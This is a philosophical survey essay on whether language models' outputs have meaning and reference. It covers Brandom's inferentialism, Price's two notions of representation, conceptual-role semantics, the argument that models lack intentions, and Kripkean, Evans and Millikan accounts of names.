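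In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Robert Brandom turns this into an account of what people do when they assert something. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a *commitment*, for which others may hold her responsible. She may also have an *entitlement* to it, which usually comes from having a reason. Suppose a customer phones a fabric shop and the assistant tells him, "The swatch is red." Her position on some other sentences is then as follows.

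| Sentence | The assistant's position |
|---|---|
| "The swatch is coloured" | She is committed to it, even if she never thinks of it |
| "The swatch is green" | She cannot be entitled to it while she stands by her assertion |
| "The swatch will probably clash with your orange sofa" | She has some reason to say it, but other facts could outweigh that reason |
| "The swatch is cotton" | Her assertion makes no difference |

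The prediction about the sofa resembles Brandom's example of a red morning sky, which *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) quotes. A sailor who sees the red sky is entitled to claim that a storm is probable, though a rising barometer may count against that claim.

The customer may ask the assistant how she knows. If she answers that she is looking at the swatch in daylight, she has shown her entitlement. If a colleague then points out that the shop has a red lamp on, she loses the entitlement but keeps the commitment until she withdraws it. Brandom compares tracking these changes to keeping score in a game.

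He calls two claims *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Let Inc(p) be the set of claims incompatible with p. Then

p entails q if and only if Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p)

"The swatch is vermilion" entails "The swatch is red" because anything that rules out red also rules out vermilion. The reverse doesn't hold, since "The swatch is crimson" rules out vermilion but not red.

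Brandom gives the example of a parrot that makes the sounds "The swatch is red". He denies that the parrot has asserted anything, because it is unaware of what it would be committing itself to.

### Reference comes last

So far the account has not mentioned a relation between the word "red" and red things, but Brandom does not deny that there is one. He describes inferentialism as a claim about whether we should explain representation by inference or inference by representation, and he distinguishes three versions:

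- *Weak inferentialism:* a role in inference is necessary for conceptual content.
- *Strong inferentialism:* such a role is sufficient for content, including its representational side, provided that the role covers the circumstances in which people apply a word and the practical consequences of applying it.
- *Hyperinferentialism:* relations between sentences are sufficient by themselves.

Brandom defends the strong version of inferentialism and thinks hyperinferentialism is plausible at most for some abstract mathematical concepts. On his view, the role of the word "red" therefore includes calling a swatch "red" when one sees it.

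In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom tries to explain reference through patterns of substitution. If the keys to the cabinet are the oldest keys in the house, someone entitled to a claim that uses either description, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", may substitute the other. If Tom says that the oldest keys in the house are on the table, his sister, who knows which keys those are, can report that he believes *of the keys to the cabinet* that they are on the table. She is saying what his belief is about, and the report lets her use his claim as a premise when she wants to open the cabinet. Brandom explains aboutness by what people do with such reports.

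He also tries to show that the resulting contents are not only about speakers and their practices. In ordinary circumstances, an assistant entitled to say "The swatch is red" is also entitled to say "I am entitled to say that the swatch is red". But "There have never been any speakers" is incompatible only with the second sentence. The two sentences therefore differ in content, and the first is about the swatch.

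### Price's two notions of representation

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Expressivism, Pragmatism and Representationalism* (2013) that philosophers use "representation" for two things. An *e-representation* varies, or is supposed to vary, with some feature of its environment, as the needle of a fuel gauge varies with the petrol in the tank. An *i-representation* has a role in inference or in some similar internal system. The sentence "The tank is empty" has such a role when a driver concludes from it that she must stop for petrol.

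The driver's sentence may well be a representation in both senses. "17 is prime" has a rich role in inference, but it doesn't track the environment, because 17 is prime whatever happens. Price concludes that a statement gets its content from its role in inference, and that only some statements also track the environment. On his view, which he calls *global expressivism*, the minimalist treatment of truth and reference applies to every statement, so none needs a more substantial relation of representation to explain its meaning. To explain why people have moral, mathematical or colour words, he would ask what each kind of word does for them.

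Blackburn objects that expressivism cannot be extended to everything. To explain why people say "The dog is on the sofa", we have to mention dogs and sofas, whereas moral expressivists can explain moral talk without mentioning wrongness. Price can accept this by saying that talk of dogs tracks the environment and moral talk does not. He denies only that the tracking gives "dog" its content. His denial is harder to believe about "dog" than about "prime", since people whose use of "dog" had no connection with dogs would seem to be using a different word. Strong inferentialists can include the connection in the word's inferential role, but then, for words like "dog", representation as tracking is difficult to separate from representation as inferential role.

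### Learning conceptual roles from text

*Conceptual-role semantics* applies a similar idea to the inside of a mind. Block (1998) explains in *Semantics, conceptual role* that, on this view, the meaning of a representation is its role in the agent's perception, thought and decisions. This role excludes effects unrelated to meaning, such as a happy thought's benefit to the immune system. Brandom's roles belong to sentences in a public practice and concern what speakers ought to accept, whereas Block's belong to states inside one thinker and concern what those states do, or would do in other circumstances. A language model could therefore have roles of one kind without the other.

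Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use conceptual roles to answer critics who think a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings because it never meets the things words refer to. They point out that "justice" and "wit" are meaningful although there is nothing to point at. We also understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", although the first presumably doesn't exist and the second cannot. We can even infer that the king of San Francisco would presumably live in a good part of town.

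Concrete words can behave in the same way. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that, very roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. "Stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and when credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

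Piantadosi and Hill then argue that text contains evidence of these relations because people with the relevant concepts wrote it. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a complicated system from a series of single measurements, so limited data can still be informative. They cite evidence that models have learned some of the right relations, including a text-trained model that recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. They conclude that models probably have some aspects of meaning, and that reference is one optional part of a word's role.

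The examples show that a phrase can be meaningful without a referent, but they don't show that a whole language could be. "Aphid-sized accordion" gets its meaning from "aphid" and "accordion", which both have referents. The stamp example is a good reason not to identify the meaning of "stamp" with the stamps people have seen. A theory like Lewis's can allow for this, because on his view a word applies to possible things that its users have never considered.

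*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "quark" and "prime number" as further examples of words that people do not ground directly in perception. But physicists connect "quark" to experiments, and most other people rely on the physicists. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that human conceptual roles depend on sensory experience, movement and shared norms, so a model could reproduce the relations between concepts without what makes those concepts meaningful in people. This is a serious worry about "red", but it is less clear what sensory experience contributes to "prime number".

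### Whether language models support anti-representationalism

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models. They call a theory *anti-representationalist* if it does not start from language's power to mirror the world, and they argue that language models fit such a theory well:

1. *Truth conditions are the wrong place to start.* What counts as true for a model depends on its training data. A theory based on truths about the outside world would imply that its outputs are meaningless, which Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive.
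2. *Models make material inferences.* Nobody programs in the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit", or the rules of logic. A model learns both from patterns of use.
3. *Models do not separate meaning from fact.* "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" reach a model as text of the same kind. Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that inferentialists cannot build the meaning of "brown cow" from its parts if it includes being dangerous. Arai and Tsugawa reply that this objection needs a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which a model does not have.
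4. *Models handle reference inside the text.* In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", attention in BERT links "it" to "that" and "pig", without any contact with a pig.
5. *Models meet the world only through people.* People supply the training text, the ratings and the prompts, and could change them all. If they replaced every "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it.
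6. *People's feedback makes outputs correct or incorrect.* Human ratings in post-training work as sanctions, and truth for a model is a matter of consensus in its exchanges with people.

Someone who thinks that a model's outputs are meaningless will not accept the first premise. But if the outputs are meaningful, depending on training data does not stop them from having truth conditions. A child's claims about Australia depend on what adults have told her, but whether they are true still depends on what Australia is like. BERT's treatment of "it" shows how a model finds the phrase a pronoun refers back to, but leaves open whether "pig" refers to pigs.

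The example of the rainbow-coloured apples may even support the other side. It would be natural to say that the retrained model *misrepresents* apples, as a map based on false surveys misrepresents a coast. Arai and Tsugawa are right that accuracy is not guaranteed, but representation does not require that guarantee.

Arai and Tsugawa also draw a conclusion about models from a theory of meaning. Inferentialists claim that an explanation of meaning should not *begin* with representation, which is compatible with every speaker having many mental representations. Similarly, a model could contain states that vary with features of the world even if Brandom is right about language. Arai and Tsugawa concede in a footnote that models trained only on text may fit hyperinferentialism but not the strong version, and say that this does not matter for their analysis. But it matters a good deal to whether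 the outputs are meaningful on Brandom's theory, because he rejects hyperinferentialism for words like "red". Models that also take images may come closer to what the strong version requires.

The claim about ratings is harder to assess. To use human rankings in post-training, developers often first train a second network to give the preferred of two answers a higher score. For scores r₁ for the preferred answer and r₂ for the other, training reduces the average of

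−ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when r₁ is much larger than r₂. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This does establish a standard that an answer can fail to meet, but the standard is what raters prefer, and raters may prefer a pleasant falsehood. Brandom insists that we can assess an assertion in two ways, by asking whether the speaker was entitled to it and whether it is true, and that a theory of meaning must explain the second. A consensus theory of truth makes it difficult to say that everyone was entitled to a claim that was nevertheless false.

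### Whether a role is a content

According to Millière and Buckner, Block himself questioned whether a conceptual role is content or only helps to determine it. The word "I" shows why one might doubt that it is content. If Ann and Tom both say "I am ill", they use "I" by the same rule, but Ann's sentence is about Ann and Tom's is about Tom. Putnam argued that "water" works in a similar way. On an imaginary planet where a different liquid fills the lakes, people could reason with the word exactly as we do, yet be talking about that liquid.

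Some defenders therefore adopt a *two-factor* theory, in which meaning consists of an internal role and a relation to the world. Others, such as Gilbert Harman, extend the role to include things in the world, such as the lakes. Either change also answers an objection from Fodor, who said that explaining meaning by operations on symbols is like taking the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" to be instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library, since the search only produces more words. But the defence of text-trained models is somewhat less appealing if their words also need a connection to Napoleon. The people who wrote the training text might provide that connection, but conceptual roles alone do not support this claim about reference.

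In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye challenge this defence using the word "and", where it looks strongest. Many philosophers think that two rules give the word its meaning: from A and B together, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer A or infer B. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even if a model's outputs conform to both rules, a simple electronic component called an AND-gate has the same structure. It outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An engineer can take 1 and 0 to stand for high and low voltage, or for bright and dim lights. The pattern amounts to the concept AND only if A and B already express propositions, and they hold that a model's outputs do not, because the model lacks the necessary intentions.

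The AND-gate is a good objection to deriving meaning from abstract structure, for the same reason that four coffee cups are not a map of Britain. A defender can reply that in a model, "and" also interacts with "not", "because" and thousands of other words, which leaves fewer ways to interpret the pattern. But more relations of the same kind do not by themselves connect any of them to the world. The objection does not refute two-factor theorists and strong inferentialists, who already require more than abstract structure. The further claim that a model's sentences express no propositions depends on the argument about intentions, so anyone who rejects that argument has no reason to accept the conclusion about "and".

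*Meaning holism* is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* notes that this conflicts with the intuition that people largely share stable word meanings. If every inference a person would draw from "dog" contributes to its meaning, then anyone who learns a new fact about dogs changes what they mean by the word, and no two people mean the same by it. Every round of training would also change the meanings of all of a model's words. Block replies that a theory can count only some inferences, such as those that explain the rest of a word's use, or can require only that meanings be similar. Piantadosi and Hill seem to favour similarity, since they think that "water" had a meaning before anyone discovered that water is H₂O and that the discovery enriched it. If similarity is enough, it is reasonable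 to ask how close the roles of a model's words are to the roles of ours, but this view gives no threshold above which the model's words count as meaning what ours do.

### Association, inference and commitment

Millière and Buckner consider it most doubtful whether the correlations a model learns by predicting text amount to inferential roles. "Red" and "green" often occur in similar contexts, since doors and traffic lights can be either. A system that only recorded which words occur in similar contexts would treat the two as similar, but in Brandom's game, calling something red rules out calling it green. "Red" is also closely associated with "fire engine", but calling a swatch red doesn't commit anyone to its being a fire engine.

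Piantadosi and Hill can answer that models learn more than closeness. One can check whether a model that has accepted "The swatch is red" also accepts "The swatch is coloured" and rejects "The swatch is green", including for colour words and objects that rarely occur together in its training text. If it does so reliably, it seems to have everything a conceptual role in Block's causal sense requires, apart from links to perception and action. Text-only models lack those links in any straightforward form, while models that take images or operate software have more of them.

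Brandom's inferential roles concern what a speaker *ought* to accept. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models undertake no commitments. To undertake one, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her, and in which she bears the consequences when she loses an entitlement. Fenoglio holds that undertaking commitments depends on having this standing, so no evidence about a model's behaviour could show that it undertakes them. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a standing.

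If a fabric shop's website chatbot outputs "The swatch is red", a customer who receives a green one will complain to the shop. The shop has to refund him, so it is natural to assign the commitment to the shop. Arai and Tsugawa would reply that ratings correct a model in training. But an owner can also train a parrot with rewards, and that does not make the parrot answerable for what it says.

Fenoglio goes too far, however, in treating behaviour as irrelevant. Brandom excludes the parrot because it lacks an ability: it does not know what follows from "The swatch is red". Children also gain standing as they learn to give reasons and to withdraw claims they cannot support. A chatbot that draws the right consequences, offers evidence and retracts claims when it meets a good objection does not have the parrot's most obvious defect. It may still be unable to bear responsibility for its claims,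 but it has much of the competence that assertion requires.

### What follows for "meaningful" and "representational"

If inferentialism is true, the shop's chatbot can output a meaningful sentence without itself making a commitment. English speakers have given "The swatch is red" its role in inference, and the customer can use the sentence as a premise, ask the shop to justify it and reject it if he finds that the swatch is green. Hyperinferentialists would require only relations between sentences for it to be meaningful. Strong inferentialists would also require that "red" be connected to seeing and acting. English speakers connect it to both, even if the chatbot has never received an image.

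The sentence is then also representational in Price's inferential sense, because it is a statement with a role in reasoning. If "representational" means no more than that, it is interchangeable with "meaningful" when applied to statements. The chatbot's output can have this role without tracking the swatch. It tracks the swatch if the chatbot consults a reliable stock list and would have output "green" had the swatch been green, but not if the chatbot has merely produced a likely colour. The sentence means the same in both cases, but the customer has reason to rely on it only in the first.

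Evidence about tracking therefore cannot replace evidence about meaning, for ordinary words as well as moral ones. A state in the model that varied with the colour of swatches would not show that the model grasps "red", because Sellars's parrot has such a state too and does not grasp the word. If Price is right, ordinary statements about dogs and swatches also get their content from their place in reasoning, so Grindrod's footnote sets aside much more than a special theory of moral language.

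## Whether a model's words have meaning if the model has no intentions

Suppose a fabric shop's chatbot displays the sentence "The swatch is red" to a customer. On most inferentialist views, the customer understands it because English speakers have given the sentence a role in their reasoning, whether or not the chatbot meant anything by it. Many philosophers and linguists think instead that marks on a screen have meaning only if whoever produced them meant something by them. If they are right, a model's outputs can be meaningful only if the model has intentional states.

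### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and *communicative intents*, the things people use expressions to get across. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that pairs each expression with the intents it can convey. An intent concerns something outside language, and to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it.

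Bender and Koller distinguish what a speaker intends to communicate from an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it. "It's cold in here" has one conventional meaning, but a guest may say it to get her host to shut the window or to explain why she is keeping her coat on. The host works out what she intends from the conventional meaning and what he knows about her and the room. The intended meaning is therefore close to what Grice called speaker meaning. Bender and Koller add that conventional meaning connects language to things outside it, and conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

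In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus may pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote such things. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and cannot help.

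The octopus example is less useful against today's chatbots than it may seem. A chatbot will readily explain how to fend off a bear with sticks, partly because its training text, unlike the islanders' messages, contains a great deal about both. The octopus also has intentions, since it is trying to pass itself off as B, but it doesn't know what the words stand for. So the story doesn't test whether words lose their meaning when their producer has no intentions at all.

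### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for that claim directly:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on an occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in the window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

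Other words work in a similar way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", we most naturally take "she" to be Maya. But if we know that Sita can see distant things only with her red glasses on, we may take "she" to be Sita. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, because the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds rather than with people in general.

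These cases might show only that intentions are needed to choose between the meanings a word already has, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. Since the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, a speaker has to follow one community's conventions rather than another's. In Canadian English "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about a car. A speaker's intention is not sufficient, because she can't use the sentence in Toronto to talk about her car if her listeners can't tell that she means the car. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think some intention is always necessary.

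The intention need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the mammal and another for the sports equipment, and if the first leads her to say "bat", she means the mammal. To show that models lack even such implicit attitudes, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons:

- Before a model processes text, a program splits it into frequent strings of characters, which often do not match units of meaning. The string "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about.
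- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its calculations indicates that its input is language.
- Training adjusts a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about correlations between tokens.
- Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers the F train and wants to tell the questioner about it. A model computes which tokens are likely to come next and chooses among them partly at random.

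The first reason doesn't account for attention, which gives "bat" one vector after a question about cricket and another after a question about flying mammals. This doesn't settle whether the two vectors amount to two concepts, but it shows that the model doesn't lose the distinction by splitting up the text. The claim about training comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, points out that one could say something similar about neurons, since no neuron has attitudes even though people do. These replies leave the second premise unproven, but they don't show that models have the relevant intentions.

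The first premise has a gap too. Sita's bat shows that a speaker's intention can settle what a word means, but it doesn't show that nothing else can when the speaker has no intention. This possibility fits a suggestion by the philosopher Karen Lewis, mentioned by Grindrod, that speakers' intentions may play a role in determining what "that" refers to when they are present, but may not be necessary. Even if nothing determines which kind of bat an output is about, the word is ambiguous between two English meanings rather than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion therefore depends on the general argument that a producer must latch on to a language.

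### Whether readers only pretend

If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, why do people learn so much from them? Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers give the outputs an *ersatz meaning* by pretending that a competent English speaker produced them. People may automatically do the same with an English sentence that an ant has traced in the sand. Suppose a reader asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." She takes "bat" to refer to the animal because only that reading answers her question and is likely to teach her something true.

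This explains why the pretence is useful, but it has an awkward consequence, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept. A reader who took the sentence to be about a cricket bat would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, because there was nothing to understand. Most people would say she had misread the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that the output cannot count as testimony, which leaves open how readers get knowledge from it. Anyone who thinks the output has its ordinary English meaning can explain both the mistake and the knowledge more simply.

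### Borrowing a name

Many replies to the first premise start from Saul Kripke's theory of names. Kripke argued that people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, or are wrong about. This contradicted the view, common at the time, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On Kripke's account, a community gives a person a name and speakers pass it on. Later uses of the name refer to that person because they trace back through those speakers to the naming.

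Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until an unreliable website tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still a claim about Peano, even though she could not have picked him out in any other way. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of contact with Peano is no more of an obstacle to referring to him than Lucy's. The model learned from text by people who were using the name to talk about him, and that history of use may be enough to connect the model's word "Peano" with the man.

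Kripke also required that a speaker who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark has received the name through the right chain, but he is not using it to refer to the emperor. Millière and Buckner, citing Gary Ostertag, note that this poses a challenge because it is unclear whether language models can form such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any intention required must be very undemanding, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that such a general intention does not settle which kind of bat the word "bat" refers to. Baggio and Murphy object to the externalist approach itself, in what they call an internalist rejoinder.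 Internalists explain the meaning of a person's words by what is in that person's mind.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch tries to explain how names in a language model's output could refer to things even though the model intends nothing. He suggests that a speaker's intention serves to keep the speaker using a name as earlier speakers did. In a language model, the design does this instead, because engineers build models to pick up words from texts and apply them "in just the same way". The reference of a name in the training text would then carry over to the output.

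In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Mitchell Green doubts that models use words in just the way people do. Models learn how words are distributed in a corpus, and there is no agreement that people learn words like that. A person can also look at a beach ball and call it red, which a model without perception can't do. Green also thinks Koch rejects Kripke's requirement too quickly. Koch considers whether it demands an explicit intention, or only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently. Green points out that ordinary intentions are usually implicit. If a speaker said she didn't intend to refer to anyone when she used "Barack Obama", we would be less confident that she had referred to him.

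Green is right that "just the same way" is too strong, but Koch needs only continuity of reference. A man blind from birth can't call a ball red by looking at it, but he can still talk about red balls. Names shared by many people are harder for Koch to explain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem for Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who suggest that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. If the main source for "Muhammad" is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells a bank customer named Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A defender can reply that this use of the name comes from the customer's file or his message, not the training text. But then the theory has to trace particular uses of a name and not just the word, which requires an account of how context selects the right causal chain. Koch has since answered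 Green in another paper that defends the Kripkean approach.

Samuel Wheeler (2025) argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that models' uses of names are not connected to human chains of communication, but that their outputs can still have meaning and be true or false because of what their designers intended the system to do. The model would then resemble Grice's traffic light, whose signals mean something although the light has no intentions. But a designer can intend a chatbot to produce true English sentences without having thought of any one of them, so Wheeler has to explain how this general intention gives each new sentence its particular meaning. The obvious answer is that the sentences already have their meanings in English, but then the language matters at least as much as the designers' intentions.

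Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of intentions altogether in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025). According to Millière and Buckner, she argues from cases of involuntary reference and from the competence of young children that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a reference. The children are the more persuasive case, since a toddler who says "Grandma" may have no intention about how other people use the word. But the toddler knows her grandmother, so she may not need to borrow the reference. In a talk abstract, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes *subjectivist* semantics, on which words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, from *consumerist* semantics, on which they get it from the language. She thinks human language has both kinds of meaning and a language model's outputs have only the second. Emma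 Borg's position is similar. As Millière and Buckner describe it, outputs have the content that belongs to expression types, because they defer to the linguistic community, but models lack the original intentionality that agency or conscious understanding requires.

### Photocopies and new names

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, though the photocopier has no intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers and regard the models as cultural technologies, like libraries. According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald call their view *bibliotechnism*, on which a model's outputs have derivative meaning inherited from the human text in its training data.

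Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful but say this is because a copier preserves the meaning of its input. They doubt that language models do this. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, training would produce the same weights and outputs. They argue that whatever makes the outputs intelligible therefore does not cause the model to produce them.

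The example shows that a model's weights don't by themselves determine what its words mean. Externalists already believe the same about people's brains, as Putnam's example of "water" illustrates. An externalist can say that a model trained on English\* produces meaningful sentences of English\*. The analogy with photocopiers is somewhat weak, because a model usually composes a new sentence, so there is no original to compare it with to check that the meaning was preserved.

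Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a different problem. A language model can introduce a new name, for instance for part of a picture it has just made out of keyboard characters. No author of the training text used the name for that thing, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the text. Introducing a name seems to require intending to refer to something by it. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that a model may have such intentions if ascribing them best explains its behaviour. This suggestion challenges the second premise of the argument from missing intentions, although inherited meaning was supposed to make challenging it unnecessary. Millière and Buckner report that Pepp prefers to appeal to a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind, which models might have through processing their inputs and outputs.

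In some cases, a less demanding answer may be that people establish a new name by using it. If a user asks a chatbot to write a story about a village and the chatbot calls it "Harrowmere", the user can then ask how far Harrowmere is from the sea. Her use of the name, and later readers' use of it, may be enough to establish it, just as people can adopt a name from a misprint. This doesn't explain what makes the chatbot's first use refer, if it does. But new names are a small part of what models produce, so the problem is a reason to limit the claim about inheritance rather than abandon it.

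### Saying a sentence without knowing what it means

Green thinks none of these theories of names is needed. He uses a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A person performs a *phatic* act by producing words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. She performs a *locutionary* act if she does so knowing what the sentence means, and an *illocutionary* act if she also commits herself to it, for example by claiming it is true. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to the fact that its first word is a noun and its second a verb. The words would still mean that a dog barks, and he might say something true without knowing what he was saying. If dust happened to settle in the shape of that sentence, it would not form words.

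Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform at least phatic acts and that their words, including "and", "not" and "some" as well as names, have their usual meaning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper by Bender and others that made the comparison with parrots famous, is therefore wrong to infer that generated words lack linguistic meaning because the text is not based on any communicative intent. The lack of intent implies only that the model has no speaker meaning.

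Austin said that in a phatic act the words must belong to a vocabulary and be uttered *as* belonging to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this requires at least an implicit belief about which language one is using, as Green has when he knows that he is speaking Swahili. Green interprets the requirement as sensitivity to grammar, which a model plausibly has, but grammar alone would not distinguish English from English\*. He would then have to appeal to the model's history with English text, which makes his view less independent of causal theories than he suggests. His distinction between speaker meaning and linguistic meaning still holds.

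### Mental and linguistic metasemantics

Grindrod agrees that the language matters more than the speaker's mind, and he gives a general reason. He distinguishes *mental* metasemantics, which explains how a mental state, such as a thought or perception, comes to be about something, from *linguistic* metasemantics, which explains how words and utterances do. Much of the philosophical debate about language models has applied mental theories to them. Grindrod thinks these theories imply that a model's states are not about anything, mainly because learning to predict text does not give those states functions that involve the world.

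Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to infer from a model's lack of mental intentionality that its outputs are meaningless. To decide whether a chatbot is like an ordinary speaker or like a parrot, we need a theory of what ordinary speakers do, and that is a theory of linguistic meaning.

Grindrod answers the objection that linguistic meaning itself comes from minds with a point Borg makes about Grice. Speakers' intentions may have been needed to establish a convention, as when somebody first uses a sign with a certain meaning and others take it up, but that doesn't mean everyone who follows the convention needs the same sort of intention each time. Grindrod accepts that this doesn't settle the matter, because Kripke held that even people using an existing name need an intention. He therefore looks for theories of language that don't require one. He claims only that the two he picks are plausible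 and explain meaning by a language that already exists, not that either is correct.

### Producers and consumers of names

The first theory comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who argued that the intention Kripke relies on, to use a name as others do, doesn't always preserve its reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He intended to use it as others did, yet it now refers to the island.

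In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans explained names by *naming practices*. A community associates a body of information with a name, and some of that information may be false. *Producers* deal directly with the bearer of the name, can recognise it, and add new information to the practice. *Consumers* pick up the information and use the name without dealing with the bearer. A woman's family and friends are producers of her name, and someone who has only read about her is a consumer. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Consumers depend on producers, but they refer to the bearer just as fully as producers do.

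Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. In training they take in the information associated with a name, and they can use it flexibly, rephrase it and expand on it when asked. He also cites experiments on *named entity recognition*, the task of sorting the names in a text by the kind of thing they stand for. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", a system should classify "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a place and "NHS" as an organisation. Models with only pre-training have had promising results when researchers gave them a suitable sentence to complete.

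Grindrod argues that if a word's meaning affects where people use it, the word probabilities stored in a model will reflect that meaning. This is a fair answer to the objection that probabilities can't carry such information, but Evans also required a speaker to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly so that one name could belong to several people. Grindrod drops that requirement. As a way to tell one Aristotle from another, he mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after an utterance, such as how the conversation continues, can help to determine what a word referred to. Green instead allows that the name may be ambiguous. A mention of the four causes would make it refer to the philosopher, and a mention of Jackie Onassis would make it refer to the shipping magnate, but in some cases there may be no answer.

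### What words are for

The second theory Grindrod discusses is Ruth Millikan's, which compares words to other things that survive because they are useful. People keep using a word or grammatical form in a certain way partly because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond to it in the usual way. Millikan calls producing that response its *stabilizing function*. The function of a declarative sentence is to produce a true belief in the hearer. A particular sentence has that function because of the history of sentences like it, even if nobody believes it on this occasion. It is also about something, because it performs this function by corresponding to a state of affairs, as a bee's dance guides other bees by corresponding to the position of nectar. The state of affairs it must correspond to gives its truth conditions.

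On this theory, a word's meaning on an occasion comes from its ancestry and not from a mental state of the speaker's. But the ancestry must help to explain why the word appears. Grindrod uses this condition to separate three producers of text:

- *The ant.* The history of "Rome" has nothing to do with the shape in the sand, which is a coincidence.
- *A bigram model.* This very simple program chooses each word only by looking at the one before it. Grindrod thinks its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use a word.
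- *A large language model.* To predict text well, it has to become sensitive to the factors that lead people to use a word, including what the word is for. Those factors then help to explain why the model outputs it.

A bigram model predicts the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" from the word "cabinet" alone. It may well fail to make the verb agree with the plural subject, "keys", although marking that agreement is part of what "are" does in English.

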